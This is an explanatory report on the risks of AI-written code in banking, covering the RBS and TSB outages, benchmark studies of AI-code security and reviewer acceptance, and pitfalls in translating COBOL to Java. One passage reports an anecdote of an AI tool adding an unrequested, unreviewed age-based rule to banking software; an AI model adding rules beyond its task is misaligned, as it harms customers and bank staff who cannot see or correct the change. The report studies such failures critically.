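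Returning to the old version of the batch scheduler caused the failure, according to the FCA's notice of November 2014. The patched version that staff had installed was incompatible with the old one, and they had not tested going back. Many jobs were missing from the old scheduler's queues, so payments and interest did not post and balances stayed out of date. Staff began to load the missing jobs by hand. They had nearly finished NatWest's Tuesday batch by Wednesday morning, but Ulster Bank's was far behind, and by Thursday it was more than a day late. The system now held files and jobs from several days, which interfered with each other, and the backlog grew while staff worked on it.

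Customers found missing or duplicated payments and incorrect interest on their accounts. Some could not withdraw money, and some had their cards declined abroad. Most RBS and NatWest systems recovered by 26 June, but Ulster Bank's took until 10 July and a system for international trade took until 18 July. The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, about a tenth of the population. The banks corrected 7 million accounts and paid UK customers £70.3 million in redress. The FCA fined them £42 million, and the PRA fined them £14 million, its first financial penalty (PRA, 2014). Ulster Bank's Irish arm paid a separate €3.5 million fine to the Central Bank of Ireland (RBS, 2014).

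RBS also did not run its back-out tests with the volume and mix of data of an ordinary night, so they were poor tests of how a back-out would perform under normal load. Internal auditors had examined the batch process in August 2010, including the procedures for backing out changes. They could not test the controls fully because nobody had kept enough records of earlier back-outs, but they left this limitation out of their final report. The group's continuity policy focused on the loss of a whole data centre, which was much less likely than a bad software change.

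RBS was spending more than £1 billion a year on maintaining its systems, and its mainframe technology was less than five years old, so underinvestment doesn't explain the failure. Since March 2014 the group has run four separate schedulers, one each for NatWest, RBS and Ulster Bank's northern and southern businesses. RBS says this makes it much less likely that a failure will spread between the banks.

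### How much of it was faulty code

The FCA names configuration, capacity and coding as the direct causes of TSB's failure, and regulators did not quantify how much each contributed. The fault that showed customers other people's accounts looks like a mistake in the access-control code, and the crash of the branch program may also have been a coding error. But data centre and telephone line settings account for much of the first week's trouble. The shortage of telephone capacity was partly a configuration error, because TSB had arranged for four times as many lines as it got.

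The fault at RBS was an incompatibility between two versions of a tool, so a reviewer who read every line of the bank's own account programs would not have found it. The damage spread because two banks shared one scheduler and a third relied on their data. At TSB, the failure spread as customers moved from the app to the telephone and then to branches.

Suppliers played a large part in TSB's failure, whereas the FCA did not blame a supplier for RBS's. SABIS relied on 85 other companies and had no experience of managing so many British subcontractors. Two weeks before the migration, it wrote to TSB that some tests were unfinished but that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". TSB accepted this as confirmation that SABIS was ready. TSB had also decided not to check its suppliers' settings line by line, because the job was large and expensive and seemed unlikely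 to find an error.

That last decision would be harder to defend now, because a short program can easily compare thousands of settings in two data centres, and a language model could help to explain the differences. Because the centres were meant to be identical, the comparison would not have needed the design documents, which TSB did not fully have, but it would have missed any mistake that was the same in both. AI could also introduce this kind of fault, since a model that edits settings can get one wrong as easily as a supplier's engineer can. At both banks, a code review alone would have missed most of what went wrong.

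### A selected sample

Regulators' reports on disasters are a poor guide to how often changes fail, or why. Sabadell's seven earlier migrations left no comparable public record, and successful upgrades don't get long reports. Small errors that never came to light, such as interest that is wrong by a penny, are missing too. Both banks also settled early in return for a 30% discount on their fines, so no tribunal tested the findings. The rules they broke concern management and risk control, so investigators are likely to find failings there.

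In written evidence to Members of Parliament in January 2019, TSB cited FCA figures on outages at financial firms in 2017–18. Changes to IT systems were the most common cause but accounted for only 20% of outages, compared with 18% for cyber attacks and 15% for failures at important suppliers. TSB added that planned changes were the most common cause of its own incidents. A bank that wants to know where AI-written changes are likely to harm it would learn more from its own incident log, including releases it reversed before customers noticed, than from the TSB or RBS failures.

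## What studies find wrong in AI-written code

A bank just starting to accept AI-written changes has no incident log for them yet, so it has to rely on outside evidence. Most of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with an agreed way to grade the answers.

Banks can usefully sort the flaws in AI-written code by how they show up, because that determines which checks can catch them. Some code crashes or returns a wrong answer to an ordinary test. Some passes every test but breaks an unwritten rule, such as how to round interest on old accounts. Other code does everything its users ask but also lets an attacker do something its owner never intended. Testing removes most code of the first kind before release, but the other two kinds look correct when they reach the reviewer.

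### Code that fails at once

Models produce much less failing code than they did two years ago. *BaxBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications from descriptions. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 frameworks (toolkits for building web programs). In early 2025, the best of 11 models produced a working program about 60% of the time. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) repeated the 28 applications in a single framework in October 2026, and 26 worked.

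A study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, found the same trend. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models solved 83% to 95% of the coding tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models.

These success rates are less reassuring for old bank software, because benchmarks come with tests that catch bad code quickly. The average task in SusVibes, a security benchmark described below, has about 67 tests of whether the new feature works. A COBOL interest program from 1983 may have none. The same bad code would then run without reporting an error, and the bank would first learn of the problem when a customer asked about the interest.

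### Code that passes its tests but breaks an unwritten rule

A program's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts, may reject a change that passes its tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examines how often maintainers would accept such changes. METR paid four maintainers of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, to review 296 patches by five models. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 real open-source problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

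METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgement is noisy. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

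Some of those patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem. A bank can tolerate clumsy code for a while, but patches that break other code are more worrying, because the damage at Knight and RBS appeared outside the part that engineers had changed. The complaints became milder as models improved. The main gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that many patches that would previously have failed the tests drew objections only to their quality.

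Each agent had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, which put the models at a disadvantage. METR also thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. But METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing new tests, which favoured the models. Several generations of models have since replaced Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest in the sample, so the 24-point figure describes the situation in late 2025.

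FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, uses the maintainers' judgement to mark AI-written code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers worked on the first version, with about 40 hours of effort on each of its 150 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each patch is run against tests that the agent has not seen, then judged against the maintainers' criteria for behaviour, damage to existing functions, tidiness and project conventions. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them, whatever its other merits.

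Cognition released the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in its comparison. The first version of FrontierCode gave both a pass rate and a score, so 49.1% may not be the share of changes a maintainer would accept. The tasks are also hard, but the result still suggests that models newer than those METR tested write code that maintainers would object to.

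Benchmarks can also underrate models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that a test written for one particular fix may reject an equally good one. METR checked for this in its own sample by showing maintainers some patches that had failed, and found a wrongly rejected fix in one of 27 problems.

The only financial example is an anecdote from David Colwell, a vice president at Tricentis, in QA Financial's *Is AI-driven software creating new blind spots for banking QA?* He said an AI tool had added a rule for people aged 43, based on a regulation it had found on the internet. Nobody had asked for the rule or reviewed it, and the tests missed it because nobody had thought to look there. Colwell did not name the firm, give a date or explain what the rule did, and Tricentis has a commercial interest in the story because it sells software testing tools. The anecdote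 does not show how often this happens.

The mechanism is believable, though. Testers usually test the values where people tend to make mistakes. If an account is open to customers aged 18 to 65, a tester will try 17, 18, 65 and 66, because human programmers often write "more than" when they mean "at least". None of those tests covers age 43. In Colwell's words, AI "creates entirely new boundaries". Testing every age from 0 to 120 takes only 121 cases and would have exposed this rule, but an invented rule that depended on age, postcode and account type together could take millions of cases to find.

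### Insecure code that behaves normally

The more convincing security studies attack the finished program. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) explains that automated tools that only read code look for patterns without testing how the program behaves, and that code can fool a language model acting as judge. *BaxBench* ran expert-written attacks against each program after the ordinary tests. In early 2025, no model produced code that both worked and withstood the attacks in more than 35% of tasks.

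In the October 2026 repeat, 17 of 28 programs (61%) worked and withstood attack in the run without special security instructions. Another nine worked, but attacks on them succeeded. With only 28 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 79%, but it is probably above the old ceiling.

SusVibes is a harder test because the agent has to work inside a large existing program. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* from 186 features of open-source Python projects that had been written insecurely and later repaired. For each feature, they took the version of the project from before the repair, removed the feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the vulnerability. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another, based on the original repair, checked whether the vulnerability had returned. The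 average task needed 175 lines of code in a project of about 236,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent and model. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code most often, in 57% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks. No combination wrote working, secure code in more than 12.9% of tasks.

One of the failures was in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, where the agent had to write the function that checks a password against the stored one. The secure version runs a dummy check even when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in such cases. Nobody logging in normally would notice the difference, but an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist. On a bank's website, that would give the attacker a list of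 customers to target.

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, has extended SusVibes to 200 tasks and keeps a running table of results. The figures below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and, for the three newest models, from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column gives the chance that a change that passed its ordinary tests is also safe, which is what a reviewer needs to know.

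| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

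The security of AI-written code has clearly improved. Working code from Fable 5.1 was about three times as likely to be secure as working code from Sonnet 4. But a good score on ordinary tests is a poor guide to security. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced working code equally often, yet GPT-5.5's code was secure more than twice as often. Fable 5.1 produced more code that was both working and secure than Opus 5 did, but only because more of its code worked. The share of working code that was secure was no higher.

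The ranking also depends on how Endor Labs scores memorized answers. Models sometimes reproduce a published repair that they saw in training, and Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that the company excludes such answers from the score. If they counted, Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3%. The scores that exclude them are a better guide for a bank, because the repairs to its private code were never published. Endor Labs also leaves out tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues.

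Haynes gives an example of why ordinary tests miss these flaws. The compiler for Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts, once had a fault in how it copied a list onto itself. It recorded the list's new length before copying the contents, so later checks on whether a position lay inside the list could pass when they should have failed. The repair copies the contents first. If those two steps are swapped back, every functional test in the project still passes. Fable 5.1 read through the compiler for about 90 steps before writing anything, and it got the order right.

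Kabanov's study, which included SusVibes tasks as well as short snippets, had similar results. Lagonsin reported that 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was built to expose. Checkmarx, the security company that funded the work, gives the same range as a share of the working code, but the difference is small because nearly all the code worked. Checkmarx says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

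Veracode, another vendor, reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that the average security pass rate across more than 100 models has stayed at 56% over four years. GPT-5.5 scored highest in its summer 2026 tests, at 68%, below the 72% that Veracode (2025) recorded for GPT-5 Mini. By the end of October, Claude and GPT-6 were in the lead, according to *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which described progress as slow. The average may stay flat while the leading models in Endor Labs' table improve because it includes many models that no bank would choose.

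### Telling the model to be careful

Asking for secure code helps only a little. In Kabanov's tests, a general instruction to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the larger tasks. Making the models reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness each task contained. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list itself, the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%.

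Kabanov found cases where a model described the exact defence it needed in its planning notes and then wrote code without it, so lack of knowledge is not the main problem. Separate security steps worked better than reminders. When the model had to write down possible attacks before coding, 43% to 49% of solutions were both working and secure, and a security review afterwards raised this to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps took four to five times as much computing, which is a small expense for a change to a payment program, but about half the solutions were still broken or insecure.

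A bank can also supply its own security rules with each task. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tested this with an agent in a different framework. Nine of the agent's 28 programs did not work. Of the 19 that did, 16 (84%) were secure. That is the highest share in any of these studies, but it comes from a single small run.

### How human programmers compare

The security figures do not show that models are worse than people. SusVibes includes only features that human programmers first wrote insecurely, so the human score on it is necessarily zero. In 37% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 avoided a mistake that the original programmer had made. This does not show that models are better either, because the benchmark leaves out features that people wrote securely the first time, where a model might have introduced a flaw.

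According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares human and AI code in Python, Java and C, security benchmarks typically don't compare AI code with matched human code. An earlier large comparison, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), found that AI code was simpler and more repetitive than human code, with fewer design and maintenance problems but more high-severity security flaws. The AI code also had unused pieces and leftover debugging lines. The unused pieces matter to a bank because Knight left unused code on its servers. The security finding may be out of date, since the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier.

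METR's experiment has the fairest human control, with the same reviewers judging AI and human patches without knowing which were which. The comparison still favours people, because it includes only human patches that their projects' maintainers had already accepted. A fair test would put first drafts from both through the same review, and METR says it did not compare them under equal conditions.

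A bank would need to know how many changes it accepts as well as the error rate per change. If a model made half as many mistakes per change as the bank's programmers, but the bank accepted four times as many changes, it would take in twice as many mistakes each month.

### How much of this carries over to a bank

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from open-source code in modern languages. SusVibes and its extension use only Python, and METR's patches came from a machine-learning library, a documentation tool and a testing tool. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* covers seven languages. Veracode found Java the weakest language for security, though also the most improved, and many banks want to move their COBOL to Java. Research on COBOL itself mostly concerns translation.

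The security results transfer best to internet banking and mobile apps, which resemble the programs in the benchmarks. One of the SusVibes tasks involved Home Assistant, software for controlling household devices, which had once let anyone on the network read an error log without logging in. A similar flaw in a banking app could show one customer another's statements, as happened to 440 people at TSB. Outsiders rarely reach the nightly batch run directly, so an invented or forgotten rule is probably a greater danger there than a break-in. None of these studies measured how often models make such mistakes in a core banking system.

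Fable 5.1 solved the Home Assistant task by reading the login code and the code that serves files before its first edit. It noticed that files served in the old way skipped the login check. Reading the code first works only when the code contains the rule, and some of a bank's rules may be recorded only in old contracts.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found in tests that agents carry security flaws from the surrounding program into the new code they write. Agents search a program for functions they can reuse, so if it uses the same unsafe method to read files in 300 places, that method looks like the project's standard. The benchmarks mostly use maintained public projects whose flaws many people have looked for. Fewer people have read a bank's private code, so an agent may find more bad examples in it.

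The cost of review will probably carry over too. Haynes calculated that Fable 5.1's run on the 200 tasks cost $672 in computing and produced 156 patches that passed their ordinary tests, of which 67 were secure. The secure patches couldn't be identified from the test results, so a reviewer would have had to read all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, and halving the price of writing code would not change that. Haynes assumed the half hour, and nobody checked whether a reviewer could find the flaws in that time. It may be optimistic, since human programmers once let these flaws into the same projects.

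A bank can build its own benchmark by copying the method behind SusVibes. It could take faults that its engineers have repaired, restore the version from before each repair, remove the faulty part, and ask a model to write it again. The faults need not be security holes, so the benchmark could test whether a model follows the unwritten rules that public benchmarks miss. However, the method requires tests. Zhao and colleagues discarded every repair that came without them, and a bank that does the same may have few repairs left from its oldest programs. For new changes, Edward Anderson recommends in Texas McCombs that teams record when they use AI and why. A bank could then compare the number of faults in AI-written and human-written changes to the same programs.

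## Translating COBOL without changing what it does

When a bank translates a COBOL program into Java, the old program shows what the new one should do. But COBOL and Java handle numbers, text and dates differently, so Java that follows the COBOL line by line can post different amounts. Most of these differences are small and produce no error message.

### Fractions of a cent

A COBOL programmer declares the size of every number in a PIC clause. PIC 9(8)V99, for example, means eight digits before the decimal point and two after it, and COBOL calculates with such numbers in decimal. Java's ordinary type for fractions, double, uses binary, which cannot represent one tenth exactly, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Rounding can turn such a small error into a one-cent difference. The nearest double to 1.005 is slightly below it, so Java rounds it to 1.00, while COBOL rounds 1.005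 to 1.01.

Java also has a decimal type, BigDecimal, which avoids this, but the translator still has to choose among its eight rounding modes. COBOL cuts off digits that do not fit the receiving field and rounds only where the programmer wrote ROUNDED. When rounding to two decimal places, COBOL's ROUNDED turns 0.125 into 0.13, while Java's banker's rounding mode turns it into 0.12.

Take a balance of $1,234.56 that earns 4.10% a year:

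1,234.56 × 0.0410 ÷ 365 = 0.13868 a day

An account that earns $50.62 in interest a year, ignoring compounding, earns about 13.87 cents a day. If the bank posts interest daily, truncating each posting to 13 cents gives the customer $47.45 a year, and rounding it to 14 cents gives $51.10. If fractions of a cent are evenly spread, truncating loses half a cent on average and rounding loses nothing, so switching from truncation to rounding adds about half a cent per account per posting. For 10 million accounts, that is $50,000 per posting, or about $18 million a year if the bank posts nightly and about $600,000 if it posts monthly. Total debits would still equal total credits, because the bank's interest expense rises by exactly as much as its customers' balances.

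The precision of the field that stores an intermediate result also matters. Suppose the COBOL program stores the daily rate in a field with six decimal places before multiplying it by the balance. The rate is then 0.000112 instead of 0.00011233, and a balance of $100,000 earns $11.20 a day instead of $11.23. A model that combines the two steps into one would change the interest on every large account.

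Numbers can also be too big for their fields. If a COBOL program adds up to 105 and stores the result in a two-digit field, the field may end up holding 05 or keep its old value, depending on the compiler and on how the programmer handled the error. A Java version would normally hold 105, which is correct arithmetic but changes what the program does. For example, a sequence number that was meant to restart after 99 would keep counting. Java's standard whole-number type can also overflow silently, jumping to a large negative number after 2,147,483,647, which is about $21.5 million for a program that counts in cents.

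*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python and tries to prove the two equivalent. Blain has a financial interest in the tool. In August 2026 Blain ran 49 of the programs the tool had proved equivalent through a real COBOL compiler, and 24 gave a different result from the Python, mainly because the proof treated numbers as having unlimited digits and so left out truncation.

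### Records, sort order, dates and job order

COBOL programs share record layouts through copybooks, which are files of declarations that many programs include. A record is a fixed run of bytes with no labels, so each program finds a field such as the account balance by its position, for example bytes 41 to 47. If a translated program writes an earlier field one byte longer, the next COBOL program in the batch run reads the wrong bytes as the balance. Translation is harder when a layout uses the REDEFINES clause, which gives the same bytes two meanings. Bytes 20 to 27 might hold a closing date in one type of record and a fee in another, with a letter elsewhere in the record to show which type it is. Java has no direct equivalent, so the translator has to find the COBOL statements that check the letter.

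IBM mainframes store text in a code called EBCDIC, which sorts letters before digits. Java sorts digits first, even when it runs on a mainframe. Suppose a program reads a list of accounts and a list of payments side by side, both in EBCDIC order. The accounts are A7 and 52, and the only payment is for 52. The COBOL program compares A7 with 52, puts A7 first, and moves on to the next account, which matches. In the Java version, A7 comes after 52, so the program treats account 52 as missing and rejects the payment.

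Many old programs store years as two digits, with a rule such as "below 50 means the 2000s". Java's current date library puts every two-digit year in the 2000s unless the programmer sets another range, so a customer born in '62 gets a birth year of 2062. Old files may also use an impossible date such as 99/99/99 to mean "no end date", which Java's date types reject. If a loan payment is due on 31 January, adding a month in Java gives 28 February, and adding another gives 28 March, so the due date moves permanently. Some products count 360 days in a year instead of 365. In the interest example that gives 0.1406 a day, or 14 cents even when truncated, which looks like the rounding error but has a different cause.

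The scheduler and separate job control files set the order of jobs, so a bank can translate every COBOL program correctly and still run them in the wrong order. Order also matters within a job. If an account holds $20 and has a $50 deposit and a $60 payment on the same day, the balance stays above zero when the deposit posts first but falls to minus $40 when the payment does, and the bank may then charge an overdraft fee. A Java version that saves time by posting many transactions at once could post these two in either order.

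### What researchers have tested

The studies from 2025 and 2026 translated single programs, most of them short. None translated a whole banking system or even a chain of batch jobs. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) explains that no general method can prove two programs equivalent. The alternatives are to run tests, have experts read the code, or have another model judge it. Most of the results below come from tests, and they vary widely with how demanding the tests were.

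*COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating 143 short exercises between COBOL and Java, and counted a translation as correct if the first attempt passed every test. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, translated 89.5% correctly from COBOL to Java but only 3.9% from Java to COBOL. A model the researchers trained on COBOL reached 34.9% in that direction. The models are old by now, but the gap is a warning for banks that plan to use AI to patch their COBOL in place, because the model must write COBOL as well as read it.

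Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) used harsher tests in *SEDCoT*. They had four small, older models translate 319 COBOL programs, with a median length of 32 lines, into C, and ran each translation on about 500 inputs. After several rounds of repair, the best model's translations matched the COBOL on 72% of inputs on average, and no translation matched on every input. Many of the inputs contained garbled or cut-off text that a clean nightly file might never contain. But some failures came from the starting values of variables, which do matter in a bank. For example, one COBOL program that compares two words reports a match when the user types nothing, because the compiler fills both words with blanks.

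Newer models have done better on longer programs. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on a public suite for checking COBOL compilers, whose programs average about 1,200 lines. The models produced matching output in 96% to 97% of test cases, and 87% to 94% of runs passed every test. At 94%, a bank with 1,000 programs would have about 60 faulty translations. The suite's programs also run on their own, without job control files, mainframe databases or live transactions.

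Blain had Claude Opus 4.7 translate 94 COBOL programs written by other people and checked the translations with a theorem prover, software that searches for any input on which two programs differ. The prover confirmed errors in 30 translations and could not check another 24. The model made no errors on 440 simple programs that Blain's own software had generated. The most common mistakes were wrong starting values and miscounts. Arithmetic mistakes were the least common, but the prover ignored truncation and would have missed many of them.

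Vals AI's *Code Migration* covers more recent models. GPT-6 Astra led with 67.7%, at about $44 a test, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5%. The scores combine COBOL-to-Java tasks with translation between modern languages, so they do not show how well either model handles COBOL.

American Express has published the largest test of a single program. *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation of 33,429 lines. The researchers used no customer data, so AI agents invented 849 test cases that together exercised 78.1% of the program's branches (the possible outcomes of each decision in the code). A generator wrote the Java, and when its results differed from the COBOL's, agents repaired the generator or the test set-up. The researchers logged 61 repairs to the Java, and in the end the results matched in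 all 849 cases.

They then planted 450 faults in the Java, and the same tests caught 47.6% of them. The table shows some of the results for faults in code that the tests ran.

| Planted fault | Reached by the tests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a write to a file | 43 | 43 (100%) |
| Deleted a call to another part of the program | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| Reversed a condition | 42 | 39 (93%) |
| Deleted an assignment | 38 | 26 (68%) |
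| Shifted a field in a shared record layout | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| Changed the sign of a packed-decimal number (a compact mainframe format) | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0 (0%) |

The tests reliably found large omissions but missed every rounding fault, because the invented amounts seldom fell near a boundary. A balance of $1,000.00 at 4.10% earns $0.1123 a day, which is 11 cents whether the program truncates or rounds. Truncating and rounding give different results for about half of all balances, so a test of 20 random balances would miss the fault only about once in a million tries. The researchers also ran the COBOL on an ordinary computer with an open-source compiler, so the tests might not catch differences between the mainframe's character order and Java's.

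Most of the COBOL in these studies is probably tidier than what banks run. Dau and colleagues had models draft the COBOL half of their exercises. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) tried to generate realistic old COBOL, but experienced reviewers found the programs too clean, with no copybooks and hardly any REDEFINES.

### Recovering the rules in old code

Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thinks to trigger, so a bank also needs a list of the rules in its old code. Engineers usually start from an output, such as the interest posted to an account, and trace it back through every line, file and earlier job that affects it, noting each condition and constant. A model can do much of this tracing. Each finding becomes a plain statement, such as "accounts opened before 1987 round down", with the lines it came from, the inputs it uses and how certain the finding is. Someone who knows the product then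 confirms or rejects it, and the confirmed rules become tests.

Some of a program's rules are explicit, in a condition or a comment, but others follow only from a default value, an error handler or the order of two steps. Ahmed and Galib (2026) mention a telecoms system in *AgentModernize* whose translation compiled but dropped a fifteen-year-old exemption for suspended accounts. They tested rule recovery on eight invented systems of 195 to 310 lines, seven from telecoms and one from banking. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, found 92.3% of the rules on average, but the code it then wrote from them passed only 23% of the tests, partly because some of it did not run at all. A current model would probably do better, but even a complete list of rules does not guarantee that the new program follows them.

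Finding 92% of the rules may not be enough either, because in a system with 5,000 rules it would leave nearly 400 unrecorded. Rosenbaum makes a similar point about capturing most but not all of the rules in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, though Rosenbaum's company, Swimm, sells a competing product.

Models can also misread COBOL while sounding confident. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a fluent summary may get the business logic completely wrong. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on COBOL, including the public code that calculates Medicare payments. Several models scored above 98% on multiple-choice questions. When the answer choices were removed, accuracy fell by 30 to 60 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32% on the longest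 inputs. A bank testing how well a model understands its code should therefore ask open-ended questions and check the answers against the lines the model cites.

The declarations need as much attention as the formulas. *CoSTAR* (2026) argues that a summary of a section of COBOL should include the limits set where the program declares its data. In the interest example, the truncation rule is in the PIC clause of the field that receives the result, not in the formula.

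### Deciding whether odd behaviour is a bug or a rule

Recovering what a legacy program does always turns up behaviour that looks wrong. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) calls behaviour "broken-as-usual" if it never matched the original design but has become part of the product over time.

Truncated interest could be either a bug or a rule. If the account terms promise interest to the nearest cent, the bank has been underpaying the average account by about $1.83 a year. A translation that rounds correctly would stop the underpayment, but the bank would still owe customers for the past and might not know it. If the terms say that the bank drops fractions, truncation is a rule, and rounding gives away money. A bank can usually narrow the question down by asking:

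- Do the account terms, a regulation or an accounting policy require the behaviour?
- How many accounts does it affect, by how much, and who gains?
- Does another program, or a member of staff with a spreadsheet, correct for it later?
- Does a change record or an old complaint show that someone introduced it on purpose?

A condition in the code that names a date or a group of accounts is usually deliberate, since few people write a special case by accident. It is harder to tell whether truncation is deliberate, because COBOL truncates by default.

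When nobody knows whether a behaviour in the COBOL is intentional, the safer choice is to copy it into the Java, record it, and deal with it later as a separate change. Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues follow the same order, first reproducing the old behaviour and then restructuring the code once people trust it. If a translation deliberately differs from the original in 50 places, an accidental 51st difference is easy to overlook. The researchers acknowledge a drawback, which is that matching the COBOL shows compatibility but not correctness. If a behaviour breaks the law or is costing customers money, the bank can correct the COBOL before translating it, so that both versions still agree.

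### IBM's argument that translation is not modernisation

On the day Anthropic published its COBOL article in February 2026, IBM's software chief argued in *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026) that the code is a small part of what a bank would have to move. According to Thomas, a COBOL program on a mainframe depends on IBM's transaction manager, database, security system and message queues. Besides translating the COBOL, a bank leaving the mainframe would have to redesign the data, replace that software, and make sure that an interrupted payment either completes or leaves no trace.

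IBM has a commercial interest in this view beyond its mainframes, because its AI tool, watsonx Code Assistant for Z, competes with Claude Code. Thomas's examples of satisfied customers involve analysing code and speeding up development, not leaving the mainframe. One of them, Royal Bank of Canada, used IBM's tool to map the dependencies in its applications, which is close to what Anthropic is offering.

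But the technical point is correct, and the same problem affects IBM's competitors in AI coding. Cognition (2026) says that agents work on Linux machines without the mainframe's job control, middleware and databases, so they can read COBOL but cannot run or test it. American Express worked around this by simulating every database, file and outside program.

The best reply to IBM is that a bank can translate its code without leaving the mainframe. Thomas writes that the mainframe gives Java the same guarantees as COBOL. A bank could therefore move to a language that more programmers can read and leave the harder questions about data and hardware for later. Thomas also says that roughly 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other systems, where the mainframe argument does not apply. The cheaper analysis that Anthropic promises would help even if every other cost stayed the same.

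*COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (De Marco, Iancu and Asinofsky, 2018) describes how The New York Times moved its whole home delivery system, in use since 1979, from a mainframe to Linux servers. Software translated the COBOL into Java automatically, years before today's language models, and the company replaced the mainframe files with an Oracle database. Testing was the hardest part, and the new system had been running for eight months when the paper was written. This is encouraging but limited evidence for a bank, because a missing salary does more harm than a late newspaper.

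Claudio González, chief technology officer of the consultancy intive, doubts that translation is worth much on its own. In Retail Banker International, González calls it a "translation trap" because new Java that copies an old design will be about as hard to maintain. González would rather use AI as a "systems historian" that recovers hidden rules before the bank decides what to replace. Consultancies earn money from such broader projects, but a bank would also need the recovered rules for a translation.

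A bank that plans to leave the mainframe should budget for the platform separately from the code. The 849 matching test cases at American Express don't show how the Java would perform with a real database and a full night's transactions, because the researchers simulated both.

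## Deciding which changes get which checks, and who approves them

Researchers at American Express built 849 test cases to check the translation of a single program. A bank that tested every change this thoroughly would release almost nothing. Banks therefore usually sort changes into risk tiers, based on how much harm each change could do, and choose checks according to the tier.

### Sorting by harm, delay and reversibility

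Three questions do most of the sorting: how much harm a wrong version could do, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the bank could reverse it. The answers combine roughly like this:

lasting harm = harm per hour × hours until someone stops it − whatever the bank can put right

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute and got none of it back. A mistaken fee rule does damage more slowly. If it takes $10 too much from 3,000 accounts every night, the bank will have overcharged customers by $630,000 after three weeks. It can refund the money, but it can't undo any rent payments that bounced in the meantime.

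| Change | Harm if wrong | Who would notice, and when | Can the bank undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a help page | Confused customers | Customers, within days | Yes, in minutes | Low |
| Monthly management report | Bad decisions | Possibly nobody, for months | The report, but not the decisions | Medium |
| Overdraft fee rule | Wrong charges on many accounts | Customers, within weeks | Mostly, with refunds | High |
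| New flag in the order router | Unwanted trades worth millions | Staff, within minutes | The code, but not the trades | Critical |
| Moving account data to a new system | Wrong or unreachable balances | Some faults at once, others after years | Often not, once new transactions post | Critical |

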